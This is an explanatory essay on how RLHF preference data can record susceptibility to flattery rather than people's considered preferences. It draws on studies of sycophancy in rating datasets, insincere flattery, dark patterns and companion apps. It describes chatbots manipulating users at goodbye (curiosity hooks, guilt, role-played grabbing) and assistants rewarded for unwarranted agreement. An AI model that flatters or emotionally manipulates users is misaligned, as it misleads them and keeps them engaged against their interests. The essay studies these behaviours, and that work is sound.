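# What human feedback records when people condemn a behaviour that still moves them

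## How ratings train a model, and three preferences a rating may express

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. It suits tasks where nobody can write down in advance what counts as a good answer. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and developers train the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT. Training now has other stages, such as practice on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. But Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that learning from preferences still has the most influence on an assistant's style, including how warm or blunt it is with users.

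The method treats a person's choice between two answers as evidence of what they prefer. This is a reasonable start, but a person can have several preferences about the same two answers.

For example, a woman who plans to rent out refurbished bicycles by monthly subscription might paste her business plan into an assistant and ask what it thinks. The app shows her two replies side by side and lets her choose one. Reply A praises the plan as original and well researched. Reply B points out that, on her own figures, a subscriber pays 20 pounds a month and costs 26 pounds in repairs, so every new customer adds to the loss. Although she dislikes flattery and says so, she chooses Reply A.

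### Three preferences about one pair of replies

Her stated disapproval is a general judgement that flattery is bad and that she does not want it from an assistant. This judgement favours B, but applying it requires someone to recognise reply A as flattery. She may have seen reply A simply as good news.

Measured influence is the size of a behaviour's effect on people, observed in their conduct or found by experiment. The conduct here is a click, but it could also be ten more minutes in the conversation or a signature on a shop lease. A researcher could measure the effect of praise by showing many users the same reply with and without it and comparing their choices. Susceptibility is the corresponding trait in the woman, her tendency to be moved by praise whatever she thinks of it. A developer who infers what people want from what moves them will label this pair A.

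Her idealized preference is what she would want if she were informed, calm and had time to reflect. Nobody can observe it directly. Here it is probably B, since she would rather learn about the repair bill before she signs the lease than after. But that depends on facts the click does not record. Perhaps she found the flaw last week, corrected it in a later draft, and wants some encouragement before a pitch in an hour. She might then, on reflection, be glad of reply A and glad that it moved her. Approval that survives her own reflection is reflective endorsement, and she can give it to this instance of praise while still disapproving of flattery in general.

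A choice between two replies has only two outcomes, so at least two of these preferences must agree on any given pair. Which of them stands alone depends on the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Stated disapproval of flattery | What moves her | What she would want after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has not noticed the flaw, and praise wins her over | B | A | B |
| She has already fixed the flaw and needs encouragement | B | A | A |
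| Reply B has misread her figures, but its bluntness impresses her | B | B | A |

On reflection, she might also reject both replies and ask for a third that points out the flaw and explains which parts of the plan she can keep. A screen that only lets her choose between the two replies can't record that answer.

Philosophers of AI drew similar distinctions before chatbots were in common use. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separated the intentions a person expresses, the preferences her behaviour reveals, and the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed. He found problems with using any of them as a target for AI. Intentions can rest on mistakes. Behaviour can reveal a preference for things that harm the person, through ignorance or addiction, and people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little. Informed preferences avoid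 some of these errors, but to find them a developer must correct for errors in what people actually do, which goes beyond simply reading the evidence. A well-informed person can also still want to hurt himself or somebody else. Stated disapproval does not quite fit any of Gabriel's categories, because it is a verdict on a kind of behaviour, which a rater may hold without intending anything in particular about this plan.

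The field's terms can mislead here. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) classes a direct comparison between two options as a "stated preference". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses clicks under revealed preferences and warns that a person may click on something that neither benefits her nor reflects her values. Both usages make sense. The woman does state that A is the better reply when she clicks on it, but "stated disapproval" refers only to what she states about flattery.

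### From comparisons to a trained assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) sets out the standard method, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which could continue a text but did not reliably answer questions. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them.

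Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and the team gathered rankings for some 33,000 prompts. Such records are called preference data. The team used them to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the reply's score. Fitting means adjusting the model until the replies people chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over.

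In the last stage, the assistant wrote replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm changed the assistant so that high-scoring replies became more likely. The team also added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a reward model only approximates human judgement and an assistant can learn to exploit its errors. Optimisation pressure is how hard this stage pushes the assistant towards high scores, and under enough of it a slight bias in the ratings can become a marked habit in the assistant. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the same pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

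A rater is anyone whose judgement enters the preference data. The InstructGPT contractors mostly judged replies to other people's prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor's guess about what a user intended could be wrong. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Many products now also ask users for ratings while they work, though Lambert notes that some companies use these ratings only to compare models, not to train them. The woman with the business plan is both user and rater. Her case shows the split most clearly because it can't be explained by a second person misunderstanding her.

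### The Bradley-Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Close relatives of it rank chess players. It gives the probability that reply A beats reply B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

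Suppose that 100 raters see the two replies to the business plan and 55 of them choose A. Solving the formula for the gap gives the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} = \ln 1.22 \approx 0.20$$

Training reaches this number by trial and correction. For every comparison, the reward model incurs a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the scores start out equal, the model predicts 50% and the loss is 0.69 each time. Widening the gap in A's favour lowers the loss on the 55 comparisons that A won and raises it on the 45 that A lost. The average loss falls until the model predicts 55%, at a gap of 0.20, and then rises. Only the gap matters, so scores of 0.20 and 0 fit the data as well as 5.20 and 5.00. A real reward model has to score a vast number of replies with one set of parameters, so it will only come near the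 ideal gap for any single pair.

A win rate of 55% is a plausible size for such a lean. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies in three public collections of human choices by how far each reply validated the user. Ties were the most common result, but when they are excluded, the figures imply that the more validating reply won about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. The lean was often strongest where agreement was the right response. But in an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants if anything liked a chatbot less when researchers made it more sycophantic than the baseline, meaning readier to agree or praise when it should have corrected the user. The differences were small, and the baseline may already have been about as flattering as people like. Some real users would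 click A, as the woman does, but plenty would click B.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses a rater's choice but not the reason for it. One rater picks reply A because the praise feels good, and another picks it because she has checked the figures and found that reply B got them wrong. Each choice adds one win to A's total. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this causal ambiguity, meaning that the training objective models only the label, not which qualities of the reply decided it or how much each one mattered.

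The record also has no place for the rater's opinion of her own reason. The woman might click A while thinking that she ought to know better, and it would look the same. Some rating screens collect more than a click. Anthropic's early interface, which Lambert reproduces, had room for notes on the conversation and an eight-point scale for how strongly raters preferred a reply, but the developers reduced that scale to a win or loss before they trained the reward model. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors who evaluated the finished models fill in twelve fields about each reply, on matters such as invented facts and harmful advice. None of the twelve covered flattery, and the formula for training the reward model used only the prompt, the winning reply and the losing reply. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), most of the methods it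 covers use only pairwise preferences as input.

A rater's disapproval, or any other reason, can still affect the reward model, but only if it changes which reply she chooses. If raters who dislike flattery also choose against it, flattering replies will tend to lose across thousands of pairs, and the reward model will learn to score them lower. The score therefore reflects whatever aspects of a reply the raters actually used, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains in its account of the formula. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests that a rater may favour the reply that feels more supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even when she does not share the user's belief. A reward model that learns from such choices to score agreement highly has fitted its data well.

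Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the more basic question of whether a click expresses a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever caught their attention. A rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference for it, may have no preference, or may be responding to the order in which the replies appear. The Bradley-Terry gap is 1.10 in all three cases. They accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good and a clearly bad reply, reflect stable preferences, and they propose tests to identify these, such as asking the same person again later or rewording the question.

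Those two tests would miss the business-plan case because they check for consistency, and if praise sways the woman every time, her clicks will be perfectly consistent. Their list also includes another sign of a genuine preference, that it fits with the person's related attitudes. Checking for this might reveal the mismatch, but only if somebody had also asked her what she thinks of flattery.

Despite these limits, the formula gives developers a simple loss that they can minimise on enormous datasets, and Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating this approximation as everything people care about. They argue that people act for reasons and weigh their options using evaluative concepts that a ranking alone does not preserve. "Flattering" is surely such a concept. The woman can use it to criticise reply A, but the score cannot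 record that she did.

### Written rules and AI judges

Some of this signal now comes from AI models, which developers use to grade replies, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes how rubrics have spread from evaluation into training, where the grades serve as rewards. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people rather than AI.

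A rubric can state a rule that a click cannot, such as that a reply should never praise a plan with a fatal flaw. But a rubric can also reward flattery without mentioning it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic replies. They turned these values into grading criteria and used them to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps. Rubrics that stressed the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than matching rubrics that played them down. The effect is modest, and values drawn at random had effects in both directions. Still, supportiveness and empathy are qualities a developer might ask for in an assistant. Whoever writes the rubric for business plans has to decide whether it should follow the woman's opinion of flattery, her click, or what she would say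 after a week with the repair bills.

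## Why people are moved by behaviour they condemn

How far a developer should trust the woman's opinion of flattery depends partly on why she clicked on the praise anyway. She may not have recognised it as flattery, or she may have recognised it and still felt better for reading it. Or she may like the warmth of such replies and object only to the exaggeration. Psychologists, marketing researchers and web-design specialists have run relevant studies, though most looked at shops, websites and companion apps rather than people rating an assistant's answers.

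### Flattery that people see through

In their 2010 paper *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta examined whether flattery still works on people who recognise it as a sales pitch. Participants read a leaflet for a new department store that complimented them on their sense of style. Whoever wrote the leaflet could not have known how each reader dressed, and participants overwhelmingly saw the compliments as a way to sell clothes, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*.

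In one experiment, some participants had five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, while others could take as long as they liked. The hurried group gave far more favourable answers, according to the university's summary, HKUST (2010). Chan and Sengupta explain the difference by proposing that each person holds two attitudes at once. The implicit attitude is the good feeling that praise sets off automatically, and the explicit attitude is the judgement the person reaches after considering the shop's motive. On this account, considering the motive makes the judgement less favourable but leaves the good feeling intact.

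In a further experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet had not complimented them. Of those who chose straight away, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back and chose three days later. Chan and Sengupta argue that by then the good feeling persisted but the considered judgement no longer came readily to mind.

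This result casts some doubt on the common idea that people judge better after a pause. Ghafouri and colleagues suggested asking raters the same question again later, to see whether their preference is stable. If praise works on raters as it did on these shoppers, the second answer could reflect the flattery more than the first. But Chan and Sengupta only tested people after three days of doing other things, which is different from three days of thinking about the leaflet.

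Participants who first wrote about a trait they valued in themselves responded less to the compliments, while those who wrote about something they wanted to change responded more. This fits the explanation that praise satisfies a wish to think well of oneself, and it means that susceptibility can vary with a person's mood. The woman with the bicycle plan might be easier to flatter on the day a bank has turned her down.

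According to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*, at least one of these studies had only 55 participants, all students. A five-second limit is also an indirect way to observe a gut reaction. Machines may have a similar effect. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which flattery from a computer improved people's feelings and evaluations even when they knew it was insincere.

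### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Behaviour can also hold people's attention without giving them pleasure. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. These apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, offer an AI friend or partner, and their makers generally earn more when people stay longer.

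The researchers first audited six popular apps. On each app, GPT-4o played the user 200 times, exchanging four messages with a chatbot and then sending a farewell. Two of the researchers classified the replies to the farewells by hand. In five of the apps, 37% of these replies used some form of emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, so the share across all 1,200 farewells was 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies made the chatbot sound abandoned, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the chatbot physically holding the user back.

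Three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults then tested how such replies affect people. In the first, 1,161 participants chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated on a 100-point scale how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

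| Reply to the user's goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds in the chat | Intent to quit (other participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook: one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

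All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye, and the paper reports that the curiosity hook increased messages by up to 14 times. To find out why, the researchers asked participants how they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived. They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, here a feeling. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on messages, words and time. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words under every tactic, but none of the extra time, which suggests that people sent short, irritated replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

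The remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, used only the hook and the neutral goodbye. The hook raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 points, but enjoyment stayed at about 57. The hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

Many people who kept writing were being polite. Two of the researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had sent at least one more message, and judged 43% of these participants courteous, 31% curious and 15% negative. Three quarters repeated that they were leaving. When one version of the chatbot, Jessie, role-played grabbing an arm, a participant replied that they might talk again after eight that evening. A developer who counts messages would credit the tactic for this reply, and would also credit it for a complaint that the chatbot was being creepy.

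The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence that people stayed. Participants described their feelings only after the chat had ended, so some may have inferred them from what they had done. De Freitas and colleagues also acknowledge that guilt may matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for months.

Readers judged all five tactics more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but their intent to quit rose clearly for only three. It did not rise for the curiosity hook, which had kept people longest, so a company that watched for users threatening to leave would get no warning about that tactic.

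However, the readers who judged the messages were not the people who had stayed, so the experiments do not show the same person both staying and condemning the messages. The closest evidence is a Reddit thread that a participant in the first experiment started, where participants called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive". It is unclear from their posts how long they had kept talking to it.

### Recognising a trick gives little protection

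*I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) examined whether people resist dark patterns better once they know about them. Dark patterns, such as a countdown on a hotel offer, are web designs that steer or trick users into choices they would not make if they were fully informed and had real alternatives.

The researchers first asked 406 UK adults how much they thought online design influenced them. Participants then looked briefly at ten screens, nine of which contained dark patterns, and described anything that might influence their behaviour. Most spotted at least five. Finally, the researchers explained each dark pattern and asked participants how likely it was to influence them and how acceptable they found it, both on a scale from −2 to 2.

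General awareness made no difference on average to how much influence people expected. Those who felt most strongly that design affected them expected more influence from the nine screens than others. Each additional trick a person recognised went with a slight drop in expected influence, about 0.6 points on a total scale that spans 36. The paper takes its title from a participant who felt manipulated by streaming and booking sites despite knowing about most such practices.

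As Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues point out, these figures are people's predictions about themselves. Nobody observed what participants would click, so someone who believes he is immune may be wrong. Participants also worried more about the effect of manipulative design on other people than on themselves, so their disapproval of a tactic may partly express concern for others.

The survey also shows that people do not always condemn what influences them. Of the nine designs, participants rated auto-play, which starts the next episode automatically, as both the most influential (0.72) and the most acceptable (0.74). They rated a screen that obscured how to delete an account as much less acceptable (−1.17), although they expected it to influence them less (0.36). Some viewers presumably enjoy having the next episode start. A survey rating is far from reflective endorsement, but it suggests that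 influence alone is a poor sign that something has gone wrong.

One of the designs raises a different problem, because it let people use a file-sharing site only if they agreed to its terms and advertising cookies. A person who clicks "I agree" to get a file may have noticed both conditions and not be susceptible to the design. Her click mostly records that the site offered no other way to get the file.

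### Wanting more while liking less

Research on addiction separates liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a friendly chatbot can have a similar effect.

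The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Adding it to Llama 3.1 70B made the model more relationship-seeking, so that it joked, confided, claimed to have feelings and showed personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cool and formal. About 2,000 UK adults talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version and to either emotional or political topics.

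As predicted, participants came to like the relationship-seeking versions less over time. On a 100-point scale, they rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because they had also come to like the relationship-avoiding versions more.

The main measure of wanting was how strongly participants agreed each week that they felt sad their conversations had finished. Over the month, this averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week for everybody, and faster for users of those versions, who also ended the study about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. Meanwhile, participants' sense that the chatbot understood them declined.

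The two measures diverged on average, but only modestly. The statistical evidence that sadness grew faster with warmer versions was borderline, and the increase came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. As a test of behaviour, participants could also spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to their AI, and about 44% did. The rate was no higher on average for the relationship-seeking versions than for the relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye.

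Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends in liking and wanting. Both rose for 45% of participants. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. Their percentages imply that about 28% would show this pattern if the two trends were unrelated, so 23% is not a strikingly high figure. The comparison between versions is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also emotional, the estimate was one more person for every 11.

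After four weeks, participants still found the warmer versions slightly more engaging. The experiment is better evidence that measures of conduct can disagree than that people condemn what moves them. Kirk and colleagues did not ask participants to judge relationship-seeking itself, and enjoying a chatbot less than at first is not the same as condemning it. A developer who wants to train on "what moves people" could draw different conclusions from ratings after the first chat and from how much users miss the chatbot a month later.

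### Liking part of what one condemns

A person might enjoy one quality of a flattering reply and object to another without being inconsistent. The explanations so far assume instead that people condemn the same thing that moves them.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In two studies with almost 300 participants each, people read a conversation between a user and a chatbot that researchers had instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. Participants then rated the chatbot on a set of statements. The researchers found three groups of statements whose ratings rose and fell together: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view without questioning it), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation).

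People who saw more excitement in a chatbot trusted it more (correlation about 0.25) and were more willing to use it (about 0.3). Those who saw more obsequiousness trusted it less (about −0.3) and were less willing to use it (about −0.2). Perceived uncritical agreement was almost uncorrelated with either. So someone who says she hates sycophantic assistants may be thinking of obsequiousness, and may still pick a sycophantic reply because of its enthusiasm.

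If so, developers could perhaps separate obsequiousness from excitement. The flattering chatbots scored about 3.7 out of 5 for obsequiousness, and the challenging ones about 2.3. The gap in excitement was much smaller, with scores of about 4.0 and 3.6. A chatbot can apparently question a user's assumptions and still seem excited to talk to her.

However, these are correlations, and a reader who already trusts a chatbot may interpret its tone more kindly. Rehani and colleagues suggest testing the explanation directly by building chatbots that are high in one quality and low in the others. Another limitation is that their participants read other people's conversations, and someone who receives a compliment may find it accurate where an onlooker finds it embarrassing. Earlier experiments found that people preferred talking to sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones.

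In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people to compare manipulative and neutral chatbot replies in eleven scenarios. Participants readily noticed replies that pushed a commercial agenda or intruded on privacy, but they often took flattery, politeness and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour. When they recognised a tactic, most resisted it if they thought it deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. The sample is too small to show how common that reaction is, but the study shows that a person can recognise a manipulative reply and still want it, so developers cannot assume that everyone who chooses one was fooled.

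### Four kinds of case

Shi and colleagues treat noticing a tactic, interpreting it and resisting it as separate steps. With the possibility that a person doesn't mean what she says, this gives four explanations for someone who disapproves of flattery and still chooses a flattering reply. The influence may go unnoticed. She may notice it and fail to resist. She may have mixed feelings about the reply. Or her disapproval may be only talk. One click looks the same in all four cases, but a researcher could distinguish them by following the same person through three further choices:

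| Explanation | Someone points out the flattery and she chooses again | She can switch off flattery in future replies | She sees a third reply, warm but candid about the repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence unnoticed | Switches to the critical reply | Switches it off | Chooses it once she knows what to look for |
| Noticed but not resisted | Often keeps the flattering reply | Switches it off | May still choose the flattering reply |
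| Mixed feelings | Could go either way | Hesitates if she would lose the warmth too | Chooses it |
| Disapproval that is only talk | Keeps the flattering reply | Leaves it on | Keeps the flattering reply |

If a researcher tells the woman that reply A is flattering, she may switch because she thinks she is supposed to. To check for this, the researcher could give a second group the same warning about a reply whose praise is deserved. If they abandon it just as often, the warning itself is causing the switch, and the researcher learns little from the test about what people had failed to notice.

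The best way to identify a person who notices flattery and can't resist it is to offer to switch it off. The offer should come when she isn't about to show anyone a plan, so that she has no compliment to look forward to. Suppose she accepts, but goes back to choosing flattering replies whenever flattery is switched back on. Her disapproval would then be sincere, since she acted on it when she could, and her clicks would show what she does under temptation. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote about people like her, who act on a desire they would rather not have.

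If her feelings are mixed, showing her the third reply, which is warm and candid, is more useful than asking her again about flattery, because she may never have separated the warmth from the exaggeration herself. If she prefers it to both of the others, then she did dislike the exaggeration, as she said, and her original click was for the warmth. Researchers would get a clearer result by varying warmth and exaggeration independently across many replies, as Rehani and colleagues propose for chatbots.

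None of the studies above directly tested whether people only claim to disapprove of flattery. Some people might, because being easily flattered is seen as a weakness and claiming to dislike flattery makes a person look sensible. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, which HKUST quotes in its account of Sengupta's work, a conspirator flatters Caesar by telling him that he hates flatterers. A researcher could compare what people say in interviews with what they say in anonymous surveys, and test whether those who condemn flattery in public avoid it when they could do so without giving anything up.

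The woman might leave the setting on even though she sincerely dislikes flattery, because she thinks it has no effect on her, like the survey participants who worried more about other people than themselves. The researcher would therefore also have to ask how often she expects praise to change her choice, then measure how often it does. If she guesses one time in twenty and the measured rate is one in three, she might well switch the setting off once she sees the figures.

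## What each method of collecting feedback records

The usual ways of collecting feedback don't include asking the woman how often praise changes her choice. The six methods below differ in who judges, when, and with what knowledge, so they also differ in whether they can record her dislike of flattery once a flattering reply has won her over.

| Method | Who judges, and when | What the judge has to go on | How disapproval could show |
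|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison of two replies | A contractor, straight after reading | The conversation and the instructions, seldom the user's circumstances | Choosing the other reply |
| Vote on replies to one's own prompt | The user, straight after reading | Her own circumstances, but not yet the results of the advice | Choosing the other reply |
| Thumbs or emoji | Whichever users bother to react, usually at once | Her own circumstances, with only one reply to look at | A thumbs-down |
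| Time spent and return visits | Nobody; software logs what users do | Nothing | Leaving, or staying away |
| Rating of a named quality | A contractor or user, after reading | The reply and the wording of the question | A bad score for that quality, even if she prefers the reply |
| Written rubric | An author in advance, then usually an AI model | The rule and the text of the reply | A rule against the behaviour |

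### Choosing between two replies

Paid comparisons depend heavily on the question that raters answer. For HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies, judging as if they had written the request themselves. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta develops the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's annotators rank replies by how engaging they are. An annotator who follows that instruction will favour a reply that hooks people into staying, even if she thinks it wrong for a chatbot to do that.

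A contractor who reads somebody else's bicycle plan is not the person being praised, which may help her recognise the praise as flattery, but she also has less reason to check the repair bill. Some of Meta's annotators judged the last reply in a finished conversation, while others chatted with a character themselves and judged each reply as it came. The team's latest reward model predicted 75% of the choices about finished conversations but only 65% of those made in live chat. Annotators in live chat may be influenced by moods and expectations that the text does not show, or they may judge less carefully while thinking of what to type next.

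The standard evidence that raters favour agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that raters would prefer a reply when the other features were equal. It used the same logistic function as the Bradley-Terry formula, but calculated the gap between two replies as a weighted sum of the features. It correctly predicted 71% of the choices that were not used to fit it, about the same share as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

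Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of whether a reply won, though not always the strongest. Truthful replies also won more often, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether raters could tell a correction from a persuasive falsehood. For 266 common misconceptions, crowdworkers chose between a reply that agreed with a mistaken user and one that explained the mistake. The workers were not the mistaken users, and they could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeing replies were unusually convincing because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. A worker who chose one probably did not realise it was false, so she could hardly have disapproved of it.

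The regression gave truthfulness and agreement separate weights, but it did not show whether raters favoured agreement when the user was wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined this directly. An AI grader labelled each user claim, for example as valid, invalid or contested, and placed each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The team checked the grader on cases such as a tenant who plans a campaign of fake reviews against a negligent landlord. A good reply sympathises with the tenant but objects to the plan.

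The 41,783 graded examples come from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors vote between two replies to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries each chose among four replies. The gap in the table below is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply scored higher on a measure, minus the share in which it scored lower.

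| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Gap in agreeableness, all claims** | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
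| **Gap in inappropriate agreement** | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| **Gap in inappropriate pushback** | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

In all three collections, people preferred agreement when the user had the facts right, which is reasonable. Agreement that the grader judged unwarranted had a much smaller advantage, at most about 2 points. Raters also tended to avoid replies that wrongly challenged the user, so part of their apparent preference for agreement may be a dislike of mistaken corrections.

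The figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena does not fit this reassuring picture. Visitors there had made the claims themselves, and they clearly favoured replies that took their side. The annotators for Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the setting shaped the judgement, since an Arena visitor picks the reply he likes, while an annotator for a project on human values may judge with those values in mind. But the prompts and replies also differed between the two datasets. The two replies in an Arena vote usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways.

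Language does not explain the difference, since the overall gap in Community Alignment was just as small among English speakers (+0.7). American annotators' preferences in that collection also varied with the kind of claim. They favoured agreement with invalid factual claims (+10.1) but disfavoured agreement with contested claims that people made about themselves (−14.2). Both figures rest on a few hundred pairs, so neither is very precise.

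The preference for agreement was stronger when the user seemed defensive or wanted validation. Among Arena visitors who had made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the preferred reply was slightly less agreeable than the other one (−3.5), so some people who ask for candour apparently do choose it. But for the same kind of user in the other two collections, the preferred reply was more agreeable (+6.7 in HH-RLHF and +4.1 in Community Alignment).

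The study considerably weakens the claim that raters simply reward flattery. Most of the advantage that Sharma and colleagues attributed to matching the user's beliefs could come from cases where the user was right or the question was open. Training on these choices could still do harm. A reward model trained on thousands of choices that favour agreement with valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with a plan that loses money on every customer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility themselves but did not train a model on the choices to test it.

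The measurements are also rough. Repeating the grading with two other AI models still showed that preferred replies were more agreeable overall in every collection. But any two graders gave the same verdict on which reply in a pair was more validating, or whether they tied, only 54% to 61% of the time. The grading also measured endorsement of claims, so warm language could win over a rater without by itself raising a reply's score for inappropriate agreement.

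These choices also don't show how the rater would have answered the prompt herself. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may want replies from an assistant that they would not give themselves. The woman might tell a friend with the same plan about the repair bill straight away, but a developer who has only her clicks couldn't tell that from them.

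### Thumbs, hearts and return visits

A reaction to a single reply is easier to collect than a comparison, but harder to interpret. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart emojis that people left on messages from Meta's assistant. To leave one, a user holds a finger on the message and picks the heart. About one message in a thousand received a heart. The team labelled those messages 1 and all the others 0.

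That labelling treats the lack of a reaction as a negative judgement. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) explains that a user can be satisfied with a reply without reacting to it, and that some replies draw reactions more readily than others whatever their quality. If the woman reads reply B and spends the evening redoing her figures without reacting to it, reply B gets a zero, whereas reply A would have got a one if she had read it and tapped the heart.

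Han and colleagues found that users gave hearts mostly to encouraging messages, friendly endings and factual answers they believed were correct. A message containing the word "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Users rarely rewarded a refusal, even when the assistant was right to refuse. The reward model the team trained on this feedback was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

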